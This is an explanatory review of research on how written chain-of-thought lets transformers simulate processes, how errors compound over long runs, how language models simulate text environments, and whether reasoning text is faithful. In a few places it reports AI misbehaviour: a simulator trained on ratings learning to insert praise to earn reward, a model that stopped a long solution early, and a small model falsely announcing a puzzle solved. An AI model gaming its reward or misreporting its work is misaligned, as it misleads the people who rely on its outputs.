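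Each instruction then takes about w tokens, or w² if the program uses multiplication, division or remainders. Here w is the number of bits in a memory cell, which grows with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time. If a program runs for a million steps on a short input, w is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, the Turing machine route could take 10^12 tokens, while the direct route takes 20 million, or 400 million with multiplication. There is little room for improvement, because the number of tokens needed to write a number with a fixed set of symbols is proportional to its length in bits.

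This construction needs a network whose width grows slowly with the length of the text. The researchers describe two alternatives with fixed width. One adds a recurrent layer, which carries a running state along the text. The other uses a form of latent reasoning, feeding vectors instead of words back to the first layer.

The text also gets longer with every step, even if the program uses little memory. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore analyze a model that sometimes writes a summary and continues from it alone. The text the model has to keep at once then grows with the memory the computation needs, while the total number of tokens still grows with the running time. For the balls, the summary would contain the current order and the remaining swaps.

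### What models learn to do with the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that these theorems, like the earlier ones about depth, don't show that training will find suitable parameters. Upper limits are more directly useful, since a model can't learn what no choice of parameters allows.

Written steps can only help once a model has learned to write them correctly. Nye and colleagues saw this when they moved from artificial programs to 212 programming tasks with solutions written by people. After training on only 374 tasks, the model with a scratchpad predicted every test output correctly for 5.1 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 10.3 per cent for a model that answered directly. The researchers then had a model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them to get the correct traces and trained on those as well. The scratchpad model rose to 17.3 per cent, while the direct model fell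 to 5.1 per cent. With traces from two further collections of code, the scratchpad model reached 26.6 per cent.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether their theory predicts what models learn. They trained small transformers to imitate a Sudoku search procedure that fills in cells one by one and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Models that summarised their progress solved very hard puzzles reliably, while same-sized models that kept the whole text failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models handled long texts better, as the theory suggests. Storing activations with 32 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference, although the earlier constructions suggest that precision is the limit.

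### An automaton in the neurons

Transformers can express an automaton by writing steps, but a trained transformer might still use shortcuts. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked inside models similar to GPT-2 to find the mechanism they used. The models were tested on three systems with 60 states each. One is a clock with 60 positions. In the hardest, the states are the 60 reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The models read a list of events and then wrote the state after each one.

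With written steps, the models were almost perfect even on lists 100 times as long as their number of layers. Transformers that answered without written steps failed on long lists, and adding loops or blank "pause" tokens only increased the length at which they failed. These transformers failed even on a solvable system, where a fully parallel method exists in theory, so written steps also made the task easier to learn.

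The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the model raised the correct state's score. The feed-forward layers near the top mattered most, and the last one contributed 72 per cent of the increase. Each of the three systems has 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of a present state and an event, and 60 of these pairs lead to any given next state. Many neurons respond mainly to the 60 pairs that lead to one particular state, and raise that state's score. The researchers could match 90 per cent of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer to a state, although only 15.5 per cent matched the 60 pairs perfectly.

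Together, these neurons form a table of the transition rule, much like the 1,200-entry table for ten possible swaps. Each entry is a lookup, and the model may have to combine the outputs of several imperfect neurons to find the right one, as in a bag of heuristics. The whole process is a simulation because the model writes down the result of each lookup and uses it in the next.

The researchers also compared which neurons were active in different situations. If A and B are the sets of active neurons for two lists, their overlap is

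|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two lists is 1 if they activate the same neurons and 0 if they activate none in common. It was close to 1 when the lists led to the same next state and close to 0 when they led to different states. The model therefore represents a state in almost the same way whichever list led to it. The taxi models trained on shortest routes failed a comparable test of their outputs.

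Changing the written states gave more direct evidence. When Zhang and colleagues put errors into older states but left the latest one correct, the model still wrote the right next state almost every time. When they changed only the latest state, accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among 60 states. A simulation that starts from a wrong state should give a wrong result here, because in these systems the same event always takes two different states to two different results. The low accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model correctly applied the event to the wrong state, but the neurons' behavior suggests that it did. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scratchpads in general have the same weakness, because they preserve the state but don't check the transitions.

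Training can weaken this dependence on the last written state. After the researchers added training examples in which the last written state was wrong, the model's accuracy on such examples rose to 89.6 per cent. Probes suggest that the model recovered the true state from activations at an earlier position, so information does not always pass from one step to the next through the written words alone.

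Models can also learn to take more than one step per pass. When the researchers left some states out of the training texts, probes found the next state and the two after it, each in deeper layers than the one before. A single pass can therefore carry out a short simulation, and writing lets the model continue it on the next pass.

The automaton was still less general than the one in the theorem. After training on lists of up to 20 events, the transformers got 99 per cent of 20-event lists completely right, 87 per cent of 22-event lists, 24 per cent of 24-event lists and none of the 30-event lists. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a state from token to token, stayed perfect. One plausible cause of the transformers' failure is that they can't reliably find events further along than any in their training.

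### Turning one hard question into two easy ones

Written steps also help with questions that don't involve a process. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may identify Texas too late in the pass to look up its capital. If it writes "Texas" first, the second lookup is as easy as answering a direct question about the capital of Texas. This explains why writing the middle step helped the models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts.

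Writing "Texas" uses the same loop as writing CBADE, but it isn't a simulation, because Texas isn't a stage that Dallas passes through and the two steps use different stored associations instead of one transition rule. Writing it helps by putting the right cue into the text. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes two proposals along these lines. Madaan and colleagues suggested that written steps help partly by bringing relevant information into the text. Prystawski, Li and Goodman theorised that they let a model move through a network of associations between the question and the answer. The paper adds that models don't always take the most useful path, and tend to follow associations they are already biased towards.

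In other cases, written steps only store partial results. Nye and colleagues had models evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5. For x = 1, the scratchpad lists −7, 7 and 5 and then gives the total, 5. Using the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent with four examples in the prompt, and from 31.8 to 50.7 per cent with fine-tuning. Unlike the lines for the balls, the three terms don't depend on one another, so the model could write them in any order.

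Many ordinary questions combine these uses. A word problem about a shop's weekly sales may require the model to recall that a week has seven days, work out two separate subtotals and keep track of the stock from day to day. So a higher score on such problems, like PaLM's on GSM8K, doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from simulation.

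## How far a written simulation can run

A model that writes down each state and reads it back can continue a simulation for as long as it has room to write. But it can make a mistake on any line, and each line starts from the one before, including any mistakes. How long the simulation stays accurate depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how those mistakes affect later lines.

### The arithmetic of a long run

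Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step makes mistakes at other steps neither more nor less likely. The probability that a run of n steps contains no mistake is then p^n. A model that writes the correct order of the five balls 99 per cent of the time after each swap has a 0.99^100 chance of getting through 100 swaps, or about 37 per cent. The length at which the chance falls to one half is

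n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore allows a run about ten times as long. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of single steps right can go about ten times further than one that gets 99 per cent right, though their scores differ by less than one percentage point.

Researchers often study long runs with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, moving only the top disk of a peg each time and never putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and a model needs about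 99.93 per cent accuracy per move to have an even chance of getting them all right.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps for an even chance | Tallest tower with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 6 disks (63 moves) |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 12 disks (4,095 moves) |

### Mistakes that disappear and mistakes that spread

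Real runs can go better or worse than p^n. They go better if the model checks its work. If it makes mistakes in 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps stay wrong, and the run can be about ten times as long for the same chance of success.

In some worlds, a later step can also erase an earlier mistake. If a line of a program sets x to 7, it no longer matters whether the model had the old value of x right. With the balls, though, a wrong order stays wrong unless another mistake happens to cancel it.

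Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, attempting a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without a separate reasoning phase. Its first 22 moves were correct. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move moves the smallest disk, but at move 23 the model illegally moved disk 5. It then wrote 40 more moves, many of them invalid, and announced at move 63 that all the disks had reached the third peg, although seven disks take at least 127 moves and 63 are enough for only six.

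An average accuracy can also hide differences in difficulty between steps. Suppose a model handles nine of the ten possible swaps perfectly but always gets "swap 4 and 5" wrong. Its accuracy on random single swaps is 90 per cent. It will correctly follow a list of any length that doesn't contain that swap, but if the list does contain it, the model will go wrong the first time it appears, on every attempt.

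### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a public dispute over how well reasoning models handle long solutions. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, as above.
- **Checkers Jumping**, in which n red and n blue pieces in a row have to change sides by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
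- **River Crossing**, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World**, in which stacked blocks have to be rearranged into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which could write up to 64,000 tokens, and OpenAI's o3-mini. A program checked every move. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and neither kind solved any large ones. Claude solved the five-disk tower almost every time, but with eight or more disks, the solutions it tried in its reasoning were almost never right.

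A constant error rate doesn't explain such a sharp fall. If Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95 per cent of the time, it would get each move right about 99.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, it should solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about two times in three. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, which doesn't fit a constant rate either.

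The researchers also found, to their surprise, that the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of room to write more. Another surprise was that the models failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping, which they only had to follow.

Claude failed much sooner on River Crossing. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, and Claude made its first mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, part of the models' success with the Tower of Hanoi came from having seen its solution many times, and a long correct list of moves is weaker evidence of simulation than it seems.

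### What the objections explain

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the experiments had mostly measured something other than reasoning. His strongest point is that the River Crossing tests with six or more pairs used a boat for three people, which made them impossible, yet counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs. We can learn nothing about the models from their scores on larger puzzles, but their failure with three pairs still counts, because that puzzle has a solution with a boat for two.

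Lawsen also objected that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks at most. However, most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models chose to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would leave out the rest to keep its answer short.

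Stopping early would help explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, but not why they made illegal moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes the original failures beyond about eight disks as broken rules, repeated states and invalid sequences. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids both of Lawsen's objections by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size, and going no higher than eight disks.

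Lawsen then asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models were usually right and needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he describes the test as preliminary and too small for firm statistics. The results are good evidence that the models know the procedure, which they could plausibly answer by lookup because it is a common programming exercise. But a computer runs the program, so the test doesn't show that the models can carry out the procedure themselves. Both sides may be right, because the models could know how to solve the puzzle without being able to carry out the solution reliably in writing.

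### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this second ability separately in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the plan and all the necessary information, so at each turn a model only had to look up the numbers for some given words and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, even when smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn. One would expect this, because small differences in accuracy per turn compound over a long run.

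But accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, while models that reasoned before answering had much less of it. A model may treat earlier mistakes as a sign of what kind of text it is continuing, as Karvonen suggested for his chess network.

If old mistakes in the text cause new ones, removing the old text is one remedy. *LEAD* (2026) compares two ways for a model to solve the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping when the prompt gives the best strategy. In one, the model works through many steps in a single text. In the other, each step is a fresh request that gives the current state without the earlier steps, and the model returns one move and the resulting state. This lets the researchers tell whether the model chose a bad move or chose a correct move but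 recorded its result wrongly.

When steps are isolated, a request that receives a wrong but possible state has no earlier states to compare it with. In the ball example, a model given ACBDE instead of CABDE can't detect the error, but a model that also had the earlier lines could check them. Each step therefore has to be right before the process moves on.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves, asked a language model for each move several times, and accepted an answer once it led the others by enough votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

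Voting works so well because the chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially with the required lead. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If an answer has to lead by k votes, the wrong one wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the chance of an error at each step is about one in 970,000, and the whole run has about a 34 per cent chance of success. With a lead of four, the chance of an error falls to about one in 96 million, and the run's chance of success rises to 99 per cent. Without voting, the run would have practically no chance of success.

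The method works only if mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. If a model always gets "swap 4 and 5" wrong, the wrong answer will win every vote. The task must also be one that people can divide into small steps with a short and complete state, and the Tower of Hanoi meets this requirement unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy, so their result is about carrying out a solution, not finding one. It does show that a fixed error rate per step doesn't put a fixed limit on the length of a run, because the limit depends on how the steps are organised and checked.

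The models in these Tower of Hanoi results date from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show the limits of current models.

### Predicting what a text environment will do

The rules of the Tower of Hanoi fit into a paragraph, but nobody can write down the rules of a household or the whole web in this way. A **text environment** is a system that takes actions in the form of text and answers in text, for example a computer terminal or a text adventure game. **Next-state prediction** means predicting what such an environment will do in response to an action. In practice, the model usually predicts the next observation, which is the part of the result that the environment displays:

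ô(t+1) = f(c, o(0), a(0), …, o(t), a(t))

Here c is a description of the environment, o(0) to o(t) are the observations so far, and a(0) to a(t) are the actions, including the one whose result the model must predict. An **agent** is a program, often itself a language model, that carries out tasks by choosing these actions.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran an early test of how accurately language models simulate state changes in text games. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the true state after one action, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators. Even the strongest models of the time were only modestly accurate when something non-trivial changed. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen without the player's involvement, such as water continuing to heat while the player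 does something else.

Training a model on records of an environment makes its predictions much more accurate. The survey reports that models trained this way on ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, predict about 99 per cent of single steps correctly. For both, accuracy levels off after about 20,000 recorded runs. Accuracy is lower for WebShop, a simulated online shop, but is still improving at 70,000 runs. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 steps is about 18 per cent, if the mistakes are independent.

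*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, extends this to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines, Android phones and desktop computers. The team trained two models to reason in writing and then predict the next observation, using more than ten million recorded interactions. To compare them with other models, the team recorded what real environments returned to agents and had GPT-5.2 rate 2,170 predictions per model against these records. The ratings cover format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness, and are combined into a score from 0 to 100.

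| Environment | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-AgentWorld (397 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 35 | 37 | 38 |
| Terminal | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| Software engineering | 64 | 66 | 68 |
| Calls to external tools | 55 | 70 | 68 |
| Average of all seven | 57 | 58 | 59 |

These scores are quality ratings, so 59 doesn't mean that 59 per cent of predictions were right. The team's model leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point, on a test the team built. The differences between environments are more informative. All the models did much better at software engineering than at search, and facts were the weakest of the five qualities. Predicting what a search engine returns mostly requires facts about what is on the web, which is lookup, whereas a model can predict a program's output by working through the code.

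Some of the training may have raised the ratings more than it improved the simulation. The Qwen team used similar ratings as the reward during training, and found that the model learned to add praise to its predictions, such as remarks that an operation had completed successfully. The team added checks to prevent this. In another experiment, training only on terminals raised the scores for software engineering and search by more than 11 points each. The team sees this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of them may come from the model learning what earns high ratings.

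The Qwen team also tested whether the predictions are useful by training an agent in 4,000 simulated environments and measuring its performance on two sets of tasks. With the specially trained simulator, the agent's scores rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one set and from 47.9 to 55.0 on the other. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the scores hardly changed. Training in a simulator can evidently improve an agent even if the simulator still makes many mistakes.

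### Success that exists only in the simulation

The observations in a simulation can each be plausible and still contradict one another. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes the file report.txt. The terminal displays nothing, so the simulator can get this step right by predicting an empty line. Many turns later, the agent tries to open the file, and the simulator has to report that it doesn't exist.

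To test longer runs, Long and colleagues had an agent solve tasks once in the real environment and once in a language model's simulation of it. They then repeated the simulated run's actions in the real environment to see whether they worked.

| Environment and simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success when repeated in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
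| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

When the prompted model simulated ALFWorld, the agent almost always succeeded in the simulation, using actions that almost never worked in the real environment. In one run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't support. The simulator's output stated that the box was in place. All later output was consistent with that error until the agent completed the simulated task, so a check for consistency alone would not have revealed the mistake.

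In Trace2Env, the system that Long and colleagues propose, a language model first turns records of past interactions into a "worldbook" of possible actions, rules and examples. During a simulation, another model looks up relevant entries in the worldbook and proposes an observation and a list of changes to the state. An ordinary program checks the changes and stores the new state for the next turn. In the run with the tissue box, the system correctly predicted that "put" would do nothing. The agent still had the box, asked for help, and found the valid command "move".

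Trace2Env had one advantage in this comparison, because its worldbook came from 40 successful ALFWorld runs that the prompted model had not seen. A person who has never played the game would also expect "put" to work. The 3 per cent therefore probably reflects missing knowledge of ALFWorld's commands more than poor state tracking. Knowledge also mattered more than the stored state and checks in tests of single predictions with GPT-5.6 Sol. From a baseline of 69.5, the average rating rose to 74.4 with the worldbook in the prompt, 70.8 with only the stored state and checks, and 75.9 with the full system.

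### Wrong rules, slips and missing state

The simulator produced the false "put" by consistently applying a **wrong transition rule**, one that doesn't hold in that world. In the ball example, a model might read "swap 1 and 3" as swapping the balls that started in places 1 and 3, wherever they are now. The first swap still gives the correct CBADE, but the second gives BCADE instead of CABDE. A model with a wrong rule will usually repeat the mistake, so voting and rereading don't help much. Correcting the rule requires better information about the world, such as the records behind Trace2Env.

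A **slip** is a mistake in applying a rule that the model has right, such as writing CBAED after the first swap. The formula p^n describes this kind of mistake best. Slips tend to vary between attempts, so a second attempt or a vote across several can catch them.

The deleted file shows a third kind of failure, in which the state omits something that matters later. Similarly, a model that has kept only the current order can't follow the instruction "undo the last swap", even if every order it has written is correct. Checking each step as it happens doesn't reveal the omission, because nothing is wrong until the missing information is needed. One protection is to keep the full text of the run, so the model can look back and find the command that deleted the file. Summaries save space but remove this protection if they leave out information that is needed later.

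A simulator cannot predict the contents of a file that neither it nor the agent has seen. The Qwen team found that agents gain less from training in a simulated environment when the simulator is not given a detailed starting state.

### Choosing actions by their predicted results

An agent can use a simulator to try out actions before taking them. In the simplest method, it proposes several actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule picks the best:

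a* = argmax_a V(f(s, a))

Here f(s, a) is the predicted state after action a, and V estimates how close that state is to the goal. WebDreamer, one of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, prompts a language model to describe the page each possible click would open, then chooses the click with the most promising description. Simulating first is especially useful for actions the agent can't undo, such as placing an order. Other systems let the agent choose an action as usual and use the simulator only to approve or reject it.

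To look further ahead, a model has to predict from states it has already predicted. With five possible actions at each step, there are 125 sequences of three steps, so most systems use a search method that focuses on the promising ones. A system called RAP did this with one language model that both proposed actions and predicted their results. On Blocks World puzzles, a 33-billion-parameter model using this search did better than GPT-4 with a chain of thought.

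The predictions become less reliable with every step. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, three in a row are all right about 73 per cent of the time, and ten in a row about 35 per cent. WebDreamer's choices got worse as it looked further ahead. Mei and colleagues, whose work the survey also describes, improved predictions about desktop computer tasks by giving the model relevant tutorials, but only for up to about three steps.

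An agent that chooses the action with the best predicted outcome also tends to choose one the simulator overrates. If ten actions are equally good, and the simulator overrates some and underrates others, the agent will pick the most overrated one. The more actions it compares, the more likely it is to choose one because the simulator overrated it.

Some mistakes affect the agent's choice more than others. A predicted shop page can match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the agent is looking for. A rough description that includes the product is more useful. Ratings of overall similarity, like those in the Qwen team's test, are therefore an imperfect guide to how well an agent can plan with a simulator. A simulator also helps only if the agent consults it, and the survey cites agents that did so in fewer than 1 per cent of their tasks.

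Unlike a model that simulates a long run alone, an agent in a real environment sees the actual result of each action, so it can discard its old predictions and plan again from there. Its simulator has to be good enough for the agent to choose the next action, and mistakes about later steps matter only if they change that choice.

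## Whether the gain comes from the words or from the extra computation

Small transformers that write down a state as they track it clearly use what they write. When Zhang and colleagues changed the latest written state, the model almost always got the next one wrong. The role of the text is less clear when a large language model answers an ordinary question, because a chain of thought could help in several ways at once.

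### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the **stored states** explanation, the text holds intermediate results that the model needs in later passes. *State over Tokens* (2025) gives a strict version, in which the tokens carry a computation's state from one pass to the next, regardless of what they mean in English.

According to the extra computation explanation, the content of the added tokens doesn't matter, because the gain comes from the extra positions where the network can compute in parallel before it answers.

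The **familiar patterns** explanation is that the written reasoning leads the model to material it can continue well. *Why think step by step?* (2023) attributes the benefit to the local structure of training data, which tends to cover closely related things together. Few texts may link France directly to the climate of its capital, but many link France to Paris and Paris to its climate. In a cruder version, a careful style leads the model to imitate a careful writer, though Wei and colleagues found evidence against this.

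Changing the text helps to tell these explanations apart:

| Change to the text | Stored states | Extra computation | Familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop halfway | Answer suffers if the model needs the rest | Part of the gain disappears | Little loss once the text is on the right track |
| Insert a wrong result | Answer changes to match | No change | Little change |
| Reword it | No change | No change | No change if the wording is equally familiar |
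| Replace it with dots | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Replace it with steps for a similar problem | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Some of the gain may remain |

More than one explanation can apply to the same text. When a model writes "Texas" while answering the Dallas question, the word stores a result and also leads to a familiar association.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

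In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made most of these changes to reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the first test, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. It raised accuracy on AQuA from 28 to 43 per cent, while on the easiest science questions the model scored 96 per cent with or without it.

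Next, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model worked out 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the choices, and picked 4.67 per cent. This is what the stored states explanation predicts. Across the eight sets, mistakes affected the answers most on AQuA and the logic questions in LogiQA, the same two sets where cutting the text short had the most effect.

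Replacing the reasoning with dots removed the gain, which is evidence that this model's gain didn't come from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference, so the gain didn't depend on the exact phrasing.

A model can rely on its written reasoning without becoming more accurate. LogiQA ranked second among the tasks tested for how much the model's answers depended on the reasoning, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The reasoning must have changed answers from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right.

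Model size mattered too. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. When models added 2 to 16 numbers, reasoning changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums. Models seem to depend on written steps mainly for problems they can't solve without them.

### What a row of dots can compute

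Dots failed in 2023, but not because of a basic limit of transformers. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each total counts. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0.

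With 12 inputs, the model was right 100 per cent of the time when dots came before the answer and 66 per cent of the time, close to chance, without them. A network can use the dots by assigning a pair of inputs to each. For example, one dot's position adds 22 and 13 to get 35, then in the next layer searches for a number that completes the sum and finds 75. The other dots check their pairs at the same time, and the answer position then checks whether any dot succeeded.

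Dots let the model do more computation in parallel but add little serial depth. A dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Even with a thousand dots, the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. If the number of dots grows only as a fixed power of the input length, the model is still limited to problems in TC0, as it is without dots. Dots could hold more combinations of neighboring swaps, but each round of combining would still need a layer.

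Pfau and colleagues also found that models have difficulty learning to use dots. With only dots in the training examples, accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent on lists of 14 inputs. The models succeeded when the training data also included written solutions that split the problem into independent pairs. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help the models use dots, presumably because a model can't carry out that kind of procedure with dots.

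Some large models have since learned to use filler without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 problems such as finding 3*da* − 79 when *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi's from 18 to 36 per cent. Dots, counting and the alphabet all raised accuracy, but filler before the question didn't help. When DeepSeek had to recall and add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 per cent.

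The researchers also cite tests by Greenblatt in which adding 300 filler tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent. It therefore seems that the 34 per cent Redwood Research reported for questions like the one about Tesla and radon was measured with filler.

To study how filler works, Brauer and colleagues translated activations into words at every layer and position. Solving the equation above produces the values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. Without filler, DeepSeek formed these values at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers. With 25 dots, the values followed the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. The filler computation therefore looked more like a single pass spread over many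 positions than like written steps.

The activations at the dots also affect the answer. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a similar problem, that problem's answer rose from a typical rank of 236 to 15 among the model's candidates. The model gave that answer in only 6 per cent of cases, but its own answer changed in 35 per cent, so the activations at the dots hold part of the information it uses.

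### Search records from the wrong maze

In the experiments on dots, the replacement text had no meaning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested text that has a meaning but belongs to a different problem. They trained transformers with half a billion parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search for the shortest path, and the path itself. The search used A*, a standard algorithm that always explores next the square with the lowest value of

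f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to square n and h(n) is an estimate of the number left to the goal. The record lists every square the algorithm considers, with both numbers, so a program can check whether a model's own record is a valid search.

Models trained on correct search records along with the paths through the mazes produced considerably better paths than models trained on paths alone. But they often found a correct path after writing an invalid search. Other models were trained on records swapped between mazes, so that each maze was paired with a record of a search through a different one. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Later reinforcement learning improved the paths without making the records consistently more valid.

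These results are hard to explain by saying that the trace simply stores the states of the search, because a trace from another maze doesn't contain the states for this one. The gain could come from extra computation or from the format helping during training, and the experiment doesn't settle which. The models also write the path as a sequence of moves, so they could still work through the maze one move at a time after the irrelevant trace. The result shows that a model can benefit from a trace without using its literal meaning, but it doesn't show that a model could do without writing in every task.

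### Two routes to an answer

A model can use its written steps and a shortcut in the same pass. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked inside Llama 2 7B while it reasoned about invented categories. A text might state that Max is a zorp, every zorp is a blick and every blick is a quern, and then ask whether Max is a quern. The words are made up, so the model can't have stored the answer.

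They found several parallel pathways, some drawing an answer from the question and others from the reasoning the model had already written. The activations mostly reflected associations from training in the first half of the layers and information from the prompt in the second half. Pan and colleagues describe the pathways as a direct attempt at the answer and a step-by-step procedure, which merge in later layers.

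A mistake in the written reasoning sometimes changes the answer and sometimes doesn't, possibly because the model can also get the answer directly from the question. If that direct route is strong enough, it can outweigh a wrong line. Otherwise, the answer will follow what was written.

### How difficulty changes what the text does

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models rely more on their written reasoning when questions are harder for them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

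For arithmetic, the researchers changed a number or an operation, such as plus to minus. For other tasks, they used five kinds of misleading text, including a confident wrong answer and a statement denying a fact. The model's continuation could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

The main experiment used Google's Gemma 2 9B and produced 21,238 continuations from 7,691 correct solutions. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions and the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows each model's normal accuracy and the share of continuations that followed the error.

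| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Small DeepSeek-R1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% / 3.9% | 55.3% / 12.4% | 38.5% / 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% / 22.3% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% / 40.9% | 40.1% / 65.5% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

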